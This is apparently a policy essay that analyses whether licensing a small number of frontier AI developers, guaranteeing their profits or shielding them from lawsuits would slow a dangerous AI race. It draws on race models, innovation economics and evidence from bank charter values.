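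*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods and attracts good staff, and its competitors copy it. Amodei denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A developer following this strategy therefore has a reason to want the lead even if its income is secure.

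In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks worse. If both motives drive the race, removing the commercial prize would help, but it is unclear how much of the race would remain.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of an AI race that includes the desire to beat a rival as a separate factor. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s, which ranges from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

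"Racing to the Precipice" includes a quantity called enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Taking slightly fewer precautions raises a team's chance of winning, which is worth more when enmity is higher, but it also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the benefit and the risk balance at a precaution level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ is larger when skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

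With three teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 leads to disaster 67 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity lowers this to 33 per cent, and at one third or below, every team takes full precautions. In this model, too, the danger falls as losing becomes more bearable. A secure income could help if developers mainly fear going out of business, but it would help much less if they fear what a rival would do with the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, but they don't list an income guarantee.

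In the model, danger is also lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing how close a rival is can encourage a team to take more risk. Any licence that makes developers publish detailed test results could therefore increase the danger, though the model leaves out what regulators and the public might do with the information.

A developer's mission can also slow it down, because a developer that cares about harm to other people takes into account more of the danger than its own stake would justify. In Gan's main scenario, if all three developers counted the full danger that their own research adds to the industry's stakes, they would cut their research share to 3.1 per cent, even with the prize still in place. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. But if a developer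 is convinced that it is much safer than its rivals, it will see little danger in its own speed and a great deal in theirs, so its concern about safety becomes a reason to go faster.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also sometimes keep racing after the expected value of success has become negative, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes. If a rival causes a catastrophe, it will harm them whether or not they took part in the race, so they may as well try to win. Fixed status does not fully remove this incentive, because a guaranteed income is worth nothing after a catastrophe, and a developer that slows down to protect that income can still lose it if another developer rushes and causes one.

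It is hard to tell from developers' behaviour so far how much of the reward for finishing first is commercial, because, as Cowen acknowledges, their selfish and altruistic motives happen to favour the same plans. Separating these motives would require seeing how a developer behaves when its income is safe but a rival it distrusts is about to overtake it.

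## Limiting the number of developers

Restricting frontier AI development to a limited number of licensed developers could slow a race without changing anyone's motives, because each developer would have fewer rivals that might overtake it. How much this helps depends on how many licences the government issues and whether it can keep everyone else out.

### Two, three or four developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan compares industries with different numbers of developers, holding constant the prize, each developer's computing power, and the stake B that each developer keeps regardless of who wins. The hurdle, the safety gain a developer requires before accepting another month of delay, rises with the number of developers.

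| Developers | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four developers, research takes everything except the 5 per cent that always goes to safety, so a fifth developer makes no further difference.

Adding a developer raises the hurdle partly because each developer counts a smaller share of the danger as its own, and partly because each has one more rival to take the prize from. The newcomer also brings its own stake, so the prize is a smaller share of the total (60 per cent with two developers, 43 per cent with four), but this doesn't fully offset the extra rivalry.

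The benefit of a franchise depends heavily on which developers it excludes. Keeping out a fourth developer avoids a rise of 6 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe, while removing the third lowers it by 22 points. A government that licensed only the existing three would therefore get the smaller benefit. Getting the larger one would require refusing a licence to a company already at the frontier, which the licensing proposals of 2023 did not include.

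These figures also assume that the industry as a whole is equally dangerous at a given speed however many developers it has, so each developer contributes a third of the danger if there are three and a quarter if there are four. It seems more natural to assume that each additional developer adds another place where something can go wrong. Gan also works through that version, in which each developer contributes a fixed amount of danger.

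The hurdle is then highest with three developers. The paper's formula gives about 7.5 per cent for two, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each developer takes the same amount of danger into account as before, but in a crowded contest its chance of winning is low and a small head start adds less to its expected gain. Adding developers therefore does not necessarily make each one race harder. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because there are more sources of danger.

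In this version, most of the gain from allowing fewer developers comes from the smaller number itself rather than from developers slowing down. If three developers at full speed create a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, two at the same speed would create a 60 per cent probability. The two would also slow down somewhat, which would lower the probability a little further.

The number of developers also affects how rivals respond when one developer slows down on its own. In Gan's main version, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than N(N−2) times B, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times B, and in the main scenario it is exactly three times B. With four, it must be more than eight times B, and below that the rivals speed up. A small group may therefore find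 it easier to slow down step by step.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also favour fewer firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. But they treat the industry's resources as a fixed pool. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed and less into safety. In their model, firms may race even when success has a negative expected value, but only if the number of firms is above a critical level.

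Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda told the University of Chicago that policy could "limit the number of competitors and then offer support" to those that remain. This is probably the closest the academic literature comes to recommending a closed franchise with state backing.

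Which model fits better depends partly on what happens to an excluded developer's chips. If they go unused, Gan's comparison is closer, because each remaining developer keeps the computing power it had. If the licensed developers rent or buy them, the industry's total computing power stays the same, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Having fewer developers doesn't always slow each of them down, though. In Gan's version with a fixed amount of danger per developer, going from four to three makes each one race slightly harder. Even limiting the number to two may not prevent a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced firms pause while capabilities are not too far beyond what safety research can handle, and race once the gap is larger. If the danger grows in proportion to the gap, they may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities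 can.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But it also finds that a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, so competition can also delay release.

The current number of developers is also unclear. In a September 2026 post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" by market share, revenue growth and capability. If he is right, the industry already has the two developers that Gan's model favours, and they are still racing. A franchise could then reduce the number only by choosing one developer.

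### Why the threat of entry matters

A licence might also change how much a developer gains from each improvement. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the debate over competition and innovation, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests in research and its profit if it doesn't. Two classic results suggest opposite effects on an incumbent's incentive, depending on what would happen if it didn't invest.

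The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a secure monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry. He uses "monopoly" to mean that barriers keep others out and only the monopolist can invent. A firm that newcomers could displace with their own inventions counts as closer to competitive.

Suppose a product costs 60 a unit to supply, and the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. An improvement then cuts the cost to 50 a unit. The monopolist now charges 75, sells 25 units and makes a profit of 625, so the improvement is worth 225 to it.

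In a competitive industry, the price would already have been 60, and customers would have bought 40 units. An inventor could charge producers a royalty of 10 a unit for the improvement and earn 400. The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 for an incumbent that faces entry. Suppose a newcomer will make the improvement if the incumbent doesn't. The newcomer could then supply the product for 50, while the incumbent's cost would still be 60. In a standard model where each firm chooses how much to sell, the price settles at 70, the newcomer earns 400 and the incumbent earns 100. If the incumbent innovates first, it can earn 625 instead of 100, so the improvement is worth 525 to it. The newcomer would spend at most 400, so the incumbent can outspend it.

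Arrow's effect therefore slows a licensed developer only if the licence actually keeps competitors out. In this example, a real threat of entry raises the incumbent's incentive from 225 to 525, which is more than an inventor in a competitive industry has. If outsiders could get around the licence, its holder might hurry more than it would in an open market.

The size of the improvement matters too. The last column below shows what happens if the cost falls from 60 to 10, which would let a newcomer take the whole market.

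| Who could make the improvement | Value if cost falls to 50 | Value if cost falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist safe from entry | 225 | 1,625 |
| Inventor in a competitive industry | 400 | 2,025 |
| Monopolist that would otherwise lose to a newcomer | 525 | 2,025 |

Security reduces the monopolist's incentive by 57 per cent for the small improvement, but by only 20 per cent for the large one. Arrow proved more generally that the incentives of a secure monopolist and a competitive inventor can never differ by more than the monopolist's existing profits, so the difference matters relatively little when the invention is very valuable. This weakens the case for fixed status, since developers are racing towards systems that they expect to be worth far more than anything they sell today.

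Developers may also lack those existing profits. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. These losses include the cost of developing new models, so sales of existing models could still be profitable. But a company that makes little profit from its existing models has little reason to delay their replacements, so a franchise would have to make its holders profitable before it gave them this reason to delay.

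Even if new firms cannot enter the market, Arrow's result may not apply to AI. It concerns cheaper ways of making the same product, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking of incentives can reverse for new products. In one version of its model, a monopolist that sells both the old and new products has a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm that must compete against the old product, provided the new product is better. A new AI model is usually better than its predecessor.

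A weakness of Gilbert and Newbery's result is that it assumes research spending reliably produces the invention. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* questions whether the result holds when success is uncertain. Because a newcomer may fail, the incumbent risks spending money to replace profits it would have kept anyway, so it can invest less than the newcomer does.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that they had also assumed patents could not be sold. If patents can be sold, a newcomer that is better at research wins the patent race, and the incumbent no longer invents just to block it. This suggests that licensed AI developers might buy promising outsiders instead of racing them, which would give the outsiders a reason to race one another.

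A threatened incumbent may not need to do research very quickly. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* observes that in models like Gilbert and Newbery's, a tiny lead can be enough to make a rival give up, after which the leader can behave like a monopolist. This would strengthen the case for fixed status only if the rival can see the lead and cannot leapfrog the leader. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds, by contrast, that if entry is free and the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance, Arrow's effect disappears and the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider.

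Licensing several developers wouldn't create Arrow's secure monopolist. With three license holders, each would still have two rivals able to release a better model, even if no other company could enter the market.

### Can a government keep outsiders out?

Open-weight models are the most obvious gap in a system that limits the number of developers. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the models. A government that refuses a licence for the next model still can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

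A September 2026 Townhall column put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. This figure is a rough indication at best, because the column gives no source for it and was arguing against regulation, and because any such lag depends on which tests one uses.

Still, a lag of that size would be a problem in Gan's model, where an outsider four months behind three evenly matched licence holders would win the prize about one time in five. The problem would be worse if the franchise worked, because reducing three racing developers to two lengthens the race from 18 to 28 months. An outsider that stayed four months behind the old 18-month schedule would finish after 22 months, almost six months before both licence holders.

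This probably overstates the danger, because open-weight developers learn from what the leaders publish and release, so they may slow down if the leaders do. But relying on this in a franchise would mean assuming that outsiders can only follow, and a well-funded outsider might be able to advance on its own.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against enforcement in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology and written when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, so the government has to find them. It could require data centres to report customers who use a lot of computing power. But as chips and algorithms improve, a model of a given capability needs less computing power, so the government has to monitor ever smaller users in ever more countries. Eventually,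 too many people can afford such a model to be policed.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open models, could be trained for less than $1 million on 384 chips running for two months. They also note that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving roughly every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after about four years. They conclude that licensing would limit the number of developers for a few years at most.

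A common reply is that licensing needs to cover only the developers that could build the most capable systems. Training such a system takes many specialised chips, which a handful of companies design and even fewer manufacture. It also takes data centres that use too much electricity to hide easily. A regulator that could track the chips would therefore not have to inspect every programmer. ControlAI's proposal to require separate licences for large data centres relies on this concentration of hardware.

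This reply is more convincing about racing than about misuse. Cheaper training lets more people reproduce last year's capabilities, some of which may be dangerous. But the leaders benefit from the same improvements and can spend far more, so an outsider with a small budget may be no closer to overtaking them. A licensing threshold that rises with the frontier would cover few developers, while one tied to a fixed capability would cover more every year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that licensing only the most powerful models is perhaps more feasible, but they think it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied.

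In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, doubts that controls on large data centres would be enough. He argues that people could train models together over the internet, perhaps using the graphics chips in gaming computers, and says that gaming then accounted for more of the world's computing capacity than AI did. However, capacity alone is a poor guide to what they could train, because training a large model involves constant exchange of data, which is much slower between home computers than between chips in the same building. Distributed training may be a loophole for smaller models but not a way to overtake the leading developers.

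His argument about theft is harder to answer. The weights of a trained model are numbers, which thieves can copy at almost no cost. If only a few companies may hold the most capable models, people and governments without access have more reason to steal them, or to bribe or blackmail insiders. Others will try to gain power at the licensed companies or the agency that issues licences. Restricting who may hold these models could therefore replace some of the competition to build powerful systems with competition to steal or control them.

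### Who would decide which developers get in

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the agency meant to regulate it. Howard sees licensing as a particularly easy route to capture, since a newcomer would need permission even to match the current state of the art. He thinks the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor consider lobbying for licences a form of capture in itself. They also warn that if thousands of products depend on the same model, one security flaw can affect them all. Another of their concerns is that a few companies would have too much influence over what speech is acceptable.

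These drawbacks don't appear in the models that favour fewer developers. A franchise could make a catastrophe less likely and still give the companies holding the franchise a dangerous amount of power.

Sacks has repeatedly alleged regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for permission or an antitrust exemption. After Amodei proposed mandatory audits and risk assessments in November, Sacks said these were fixed costs that large developers could absorb, according to an Axios story carried by Ya Libnan. He also said the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

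The point about fixed costs has some merit. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Few start-ups could pay anything like that. Townhall contrasts audits with legal liability, which burdens small companies less because it grows with the harm a product can do.

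In an autumn 2026 article, Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, also opposes self-regulation and an antitrust exemption. She suggests mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. She cites chartered banks, medicines and nuclear materials as evidence that the United States can regulate risky industries, so she doesn't oppose licensing as such.

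Khan is concerned about companies that control a technology along with its inputs and distribution. Breaking up the AI giants by separating developers from their data centres or sales channels would not necessarily create another frontier developer, so it need not make a race worse by adding competitors.

Anthropic's defenders have answered the charge in several ways. The Decoder reports that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a firm, sincere or not, may support rules for the whole industry because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

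That explanation also weakens Sacks's suggestion that the two leaders should just slow down. In Gan's model, two developers acting separately still race, with a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe, although both would gain from a common rule. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would therefore ask for binding rules. Because a company that wanted protection from competitors would do the same, support for regulation doesn't show which motive a company has.

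Good motives wouldn't prevent capture later, either. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which approved no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The case suggests that a government can keep an industry closed for decades, at least where nobody can operate in secret, and that a regulator may go on protecting existing companies long after conditions have changed.

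AI licence holders would benefit from keeping newcomers out and loosening any limits on their own work. A regulator they had captured might do both. The number of developers would then stay low, but those with licences could race as hard as before.

Clark's thresholds would protect a start-up only while it stayed small. Once it came close enough to the frontier to challenge the leaders, it would need a licence, which it could not get under a closed franchise. Keeping out new frontier developers is how a closed franchise is supposed to slow the race, so its supporters can't treat this exclusion as a side effect.

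## Protected profits that a developer could lose

Keeping newcomers out of an industry usually raises the profits of the companies already in it. Critics count those profits as a drawback of licensing, but the profits might also help a government enforce its rules. A company that earns more with a licence than without one has something to lose if it breaks the licence's conditions.

The idea comes mainly from research on banks, which need a charter (a licence to operate). *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) defines a bank's charter value as the present value of the profits it expects from market power. Other economists use the term "franchise value", sometimes in a wider sense. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) includes profits that come from efficiency or from good relationships with borrowers. For an AI developer, the threat of losing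 a licence is limited to the profits that would disappear with it.

### How much a developer must have to lose

Suppose a licence brings a developer extra profits of R every year for as long as it holds the licence. Those profits are worth R/ρ today, where ρ is the developer's discount rate, now measured per year. Breaking a condition of the licence would bring it a gain of G, with a chance p that the government finds out and takes the licence away. The breach then costs pR/ρ on average, so a developer interested only in money keeps to the condition if

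pR/ρ ≥ G

A hypothetical licence that brings in $2 billion a year indefinitely is worth $20 billion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If a developer that breaches its terms has a 50 per cent chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $10 billion. The table shows the results for other values.

| Breach | R | ρ | p | Expected loss | G | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
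| Skipping a required test | $2bn | 10% | 50% | $10bn | $3bn | Yes |
| The same, but hard to detect | $2bn | 10% | 10% | $2bn | $3bn | No |
| The same, by a developer that needs money soon | $2bn | 40% | 50% | $2.5bn | $3bn | No |
| Breaking a speed limit to win a lasting lead | $2bn | 10% | 50% | $10bn | $1,000bn | No |

The last row is closest to a capability race. With the same p and ρ, the licence would have to bring in $200 billion a year to deter a breach worth $1 trillion. Even if the government caught every breach, the licence would have to bring in $100 billion a year, which customers would pay through higher prices. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI is worth $1 trillion, but the developer will decide based on what it believes at the time.

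A lower discount rate makes the licence more valuable, but it also makes a lasting lead more valuable, so a patient developer is not necessarily easier to deter. If the lead brings extra profits of g every year, G equals g/ρ, and the discount rate cancels out of the condition, leaving pR ≥ g. With a 50 per cent chance of losing the licence, the annual protected profits must be at least twice the annual extra profits from leading.

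This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even after losing the licence, perhaps by selling the forbidden model abroad. If the government can take away the gain too, the developer benefits only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes pR/ρ ≥ (1 − p)G. With p at 50 per cent, the $20 billion licence now deters breaches worth up to $20 billion instead of $10 billion. With p at 90 per cent, it deters breaches worth up to $180 billion instead of $18 billion, so taking away the gain has the same effect as a tenfold increase in protected profits. But to deter the trillion-dollar breach, the government would still have to catch and punish just over 98 per cent of offenders.

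Protected profits therefore seem best suited to enforcing conditions that are easy to follow and check, such as publishing test results or reporting accidents. They are a much weaker safeguard against a developer that secretly moves computing power into research because it thinks it could gain a decisive lead.

### Why a bank with little to lose may gamble

Deposit insurance gives banks a reason to take too much risk. Because the government guarantees their money, depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with it. The bank keeps the profit from a successful gamble, but the insurer bears much of the loss if the gamble fails. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, work out when the prospect of losing future profits will keep a bank careful.

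In their model, a bank repeatedly chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble, which has a lower average return but pays more if it succeeds. The regulator can't see which the bank has chosen. At the end of each period, however, it closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. The bank invests prudently if

π<sub>G</sub> − π<sub>P</sub> ≤ (1 − θ)δV

Here π<sub>G</sub> and π<sub>P</sub> are the profits the bank expects this period from gambling and from prudence, and θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds. V is the value of staying in business and investing prudently, and δ is what a dollar next period is worth now. The left side corresponds to G in the condition for developers, and the right side to pR/ρ.

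A hypothetical bank illustrates the effect of competition. It has $100 million in deposits and can earn 8 per cent on prudent loans. It can instead take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of paying 12 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of closing the bank. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

| Interest paid to depositors | Prudent profit | Expected profit from gambling | Gain from gambling | Expected loss of future profits |
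|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5.0m | $8.1m | $3.1m | $4.5m |
| 6% | $2.0m | $5.4m | $3.4m | $1.8m |

When the bank pays depositors 3 per cent, it invests prudently because it has too much to lose. If competition for deposits pushes the rate to 6 per cent, it gambles, because its future profits are worth much less while the gain from gambling has hardly changed. A legal ceiling of 4.4 per cent on deposit rates would be just low enough to keep this bank prudent.

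The United States had such ceilings under a rule called Regulation Q. Hellmann and colleagues point out that the country abolished them before the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders that cost an estimated $180 billion. The sequence fits their argument, but financial liberalisation also gave lenders new freedom over what they could invest in, so removing the ceilings may not have been the deciding factor.

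Limiting the number of banks also raises their profits, but in the model it is less effective at discouraging gambling. A bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more on each extra deposit than a prudent bank does, so even with fewer rivals it will offer a higher rate to attract their depositors. Limiting the number of AI developers could have the same weakness if they remained free to bid against one another for chips, researchers and customers, because the bidding might use up the profits that were supposed to restrain them.

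According to the model, expensive safety rules could also partly defeat themselves. Regulators usually require banks to fund some of their lending with their own capital, which gives the owners more to lose if a gamble fails. But capital is costly, so the requirement also lowers the bank's future profits. Hellmann and colleagues find that for a sufficiently patient bank, the lost profits outweigh the owners' added stake, and the requirement makes gambling more attractive. Yearly audits and tests might similarly reduce what an AI licence is worth, though unlike a capital requirement they could also uncover breaches.

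An upfront fee avoids this problem because the developer can't get it back, so losing the licence would still mean losing all the future profits. Hellmann and colleagues suggest such a fee for banks to stop newcomers from entering and competing the profits away. A government could presumably sell AI licences for most of their value in the same way without weakening the threat of revoking them.

When a bank's gamble fails, the loss shows up in its accounts and the regulator can close the bank. A failed gamble by an AI developer might cause a catastrophe, after which withdrawing its licence would achieve little. The AI regulator would therefore have to detect the gamble before it failed and punish a developer that had not yet hurt anyone.

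### What happened to American banks

The best-known test of these ideas is Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). Keeley asked why American deposit insurance had worked well for most of its 50-year history but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that growing competition had reduced charter values, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. An earlier version of the paper (1988) used data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks).

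Keeley estimated charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Furlong and Kwan report that the average on this measure fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Charter values tended to fall when states eased limits on in-state branches, but easing limits on interstate branches had no statistically significant effect. Hellmann and colleagues cite Keeley's results as linking the reforms to lower franchise values and more bank failures.

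Demsetz and colleagues similarly found that between 1986 and 1994, banks with high franchise value held more capital and had less risky portfolios. But cause and effect could run the other way in such comparisons, since investors will pay less for a bank they think is in danger. A careful bank might also be well managed in other ways that make it more profitable.

*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) deals with part of this problem. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. They began lifting these bans in the 1980s, at different times and often only for banks from particular states. Banks tend to expand to places nearby, so when California let in banks from Arizona, a bank in southern California could expect more new competition than one in the north. The paper uses these differences to compare banks within the same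 state and year, so a local recession, for example, could not easily explain the results.

The study covered 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. Moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to competition raised both the volatility of its share price and its average loss on its worst trading days by about 50 per cent. Profits and charter values fell, which is consistent with Keeley's argument. But banks also lent more to new customers, whom they knew less well, and moved into less traditional business. The study therefore supports the claim that competition made banks riskier more strongly than the claim that they took risks because they had less to lose.

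However, Furlong and Kwan describe a 1998 study in which Jayaratne and Strahan found that the same reforms, which allowed banks to open branches statewide, were followed by lower loan losses and operating costs, apparently because efficient banks grew at the expense of inefficient ones. Jiang and colleagues object that something else about a state could have affected both the date of its reform and the health of its banks.

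Regulators are still interested in the idea. After several American banks failed in 2023, the San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* suggested that fear of losing franchise value could discourage risk-taking and help stabilise the system.

### Profitable banks that took more risk

The opposite case begins with *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005), which reviewed the existing evidence, called it "mixed", and identified a reason why banks with less competition might be riskier. A bank with few rivals can charge more for loans. Borrowers who pay high interest need high returns to make a profit, so they choose riskier projects, and more of them default. Earlier models missed this because they let banks compete for deposits but not for loans.

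High interest from borrowers who repay can outweigh this effect, since it gives the bank a cushion against losses. Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, tested the effect on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialised countries between 1993 and 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets, where a few banks held most of the business, earned higher profits but were also more likely to fail, whereas the charter-value argument predicts that they would be less likely to fail.

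Concentration is an imperfect measure of competition, however. Jiang and colleagues note that when American states removed barriers to competition, their banking industries became more concentrated, so a market with few banks may have seen fierce competition.

This mechanism also seems unlikely to carry over to AI, because it depends on borrowers who react to high interest rates by taking more risk with the bank's money. Customers who pay a developer high prices don't endanger the developer in that way. Boyd and his co-authors weaken the banking evidence for protected profits, but they give no reason to expect such profits to make an AI developer reckless.

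The 2008 financial crisis suggests a more relevant reason to doubt that protected profits restrain risk-taking. Furlong and Kwan found that more than half of publicly traded bank holding companies had a market value below their book value in 1990, but that almost all had recovered by the end of 2003. The banks had plenty to lose by then, but that did not prevent the crisis five years later.

*Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) starts with companies that had very profitable businesses and still took enormous risks. The Swiss bank UBS earned more than 30 per cent a year on the capital in its wealth management business. It built a large portfolio of credit derivatives in two years, lost over $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. Washington Mutual, which had a profitable business with consumers and small firms, lost $22 billion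 on risky mortgages and went into liquidation. The insurer AIG was one of only three American companies with the highest credit rating, and it lost over $100 billion.

Their explanation is that a safe, profitable core business lets a company borrow more and put the money into risky investments on the side. In the traditional argument, the size of the gamble is fixed, so higher profits only give the company more to lose. If the company can choose the size, higher profits may let it make a gamble big enough to be worth the risk of losing them.

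Suppose a company can borrow to invest outside its main business. After interest, a safe investment earns 1 per cent, while a risky one earns 4 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the company.

| Value of core business | Amount borrowed | Value to owners if safe | Value to owners if risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $15bn | $10.15bn | $10.07bn |
| $20bn | $45bn | $20.45bn | $20.71bn |

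The company with more to lose takes the risk because its better core business lets it borrow three times as much money. If it could borrow only twice as much, it would stay with the safe investment. In the full model, too, looser borrowing limits increase the danger.

These cases would be misleading if the companies' profits were high because they took risks. Martynova and colleagues reply that UBS and AIG earned their profits in relatively safe parts of their business. But a model and three striking examples do not show how often profitable banks behave this way.

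Protected profits could help fund the AI race, because a developer with a secure income could raise money for larger training runs. A bigger R would then also mean a bigger G. Some of the money might go into safety instead, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A licence that also capped computing power would give the developer less opportunity to spend the money on speed, much as limits on borrowing restrain a bank.

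Martynova and colleagues also find that a bank may take more care in its core business so that it can take larger risks elsewhere. A developer could similarly have an excellent record with its licensed products while taking risks in its internal research. An inspector who looked only at released models would miss those risks.

### Protection from lawsuits as the reward

The benefit that a developer stands to lose could be legal protection instead of profit from restricted competition. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from tort liability (lawsuits by people who have suffered harm) when the harm came from users misusing their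 models.

In the condition, R is then the yearly cost of the lawsuits that the developer avoids. If it would otherwise expect to pay $500 million a year and its discount rate is 10 per cent, permanent protection is worth $5 billion. If breaking the standard has a 50 per cent chance of ending the protection, the threat of losing it deters breaches worth up to $2.5 billion to the developer. Real values could be much lower, since even without the scheme courts might rarely hold a developer responsible for what its users did.

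This arrangement avoids several problems of a closed franchise. Any frontier developer could seek certification, so the government would not have to choose the winners or keep prices high. It also would not have to close a developer to punish it, because an uncertified company could continue to operate under ordinary liability law, as all developers do now.

That also limits how much the scheme could slow a race. The scheme doesn't remove rivals or reduce the reward for finishing first. A developer that saw a chance of a decisive lead could give up its certificate and accept the risk of being sued. Ball designed the scheme to provide some oversight during a period of rapid change, not to stop developers from competing.

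Legal protection also removes a cost that might have made developers careful, and Gan's model suggests that such costs can slow a race considerably. Ball's scheme would cover only misuse by users, so a developer could still be liable for other harms. For misuse, though, the standard of care would have to make developers as careful as the fear of lawsuits would have. Ball wants several certifying organisations to compete over cost and methods, with safeguards against a race to the bottom, but developers would have an interest in finding the least demanding one.

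### Could a government take the licence away?

A government that offers a fixed status must promise that the developer will keep its licence if a rival overtakes it and lose it if it breaks the rules. The developer must believe both promises, and if it doubts the first, it will go on racing. A law could in principle provide for both by making the licence depend on conduct and not on capability. Getting officials to apply the law when it hurts the government is harder.

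If a developer secretly breaks a limit on speed and ends up with the best model in the world, its government may want that model for defence or intelligence. Shutting the developer down would waste something valuable and might hand the lead to another country. Punishment therefore becomes less likely as the breach becomes more successful (p falls as G rises).

In the first example, suppose inspectors find 80 per cent of breaches but the government withdraws the licence in only one case out of ten. The chance of losing the licence is then 8 per cent, so the $20 billion licence deters breaches worth up to $1.6 billion. Even if inspectors found every breach, this would rise only to $2 billion. Hellmann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the regulator always closes an insolvent bank, but governments rescued UBS and AIG in 2008.

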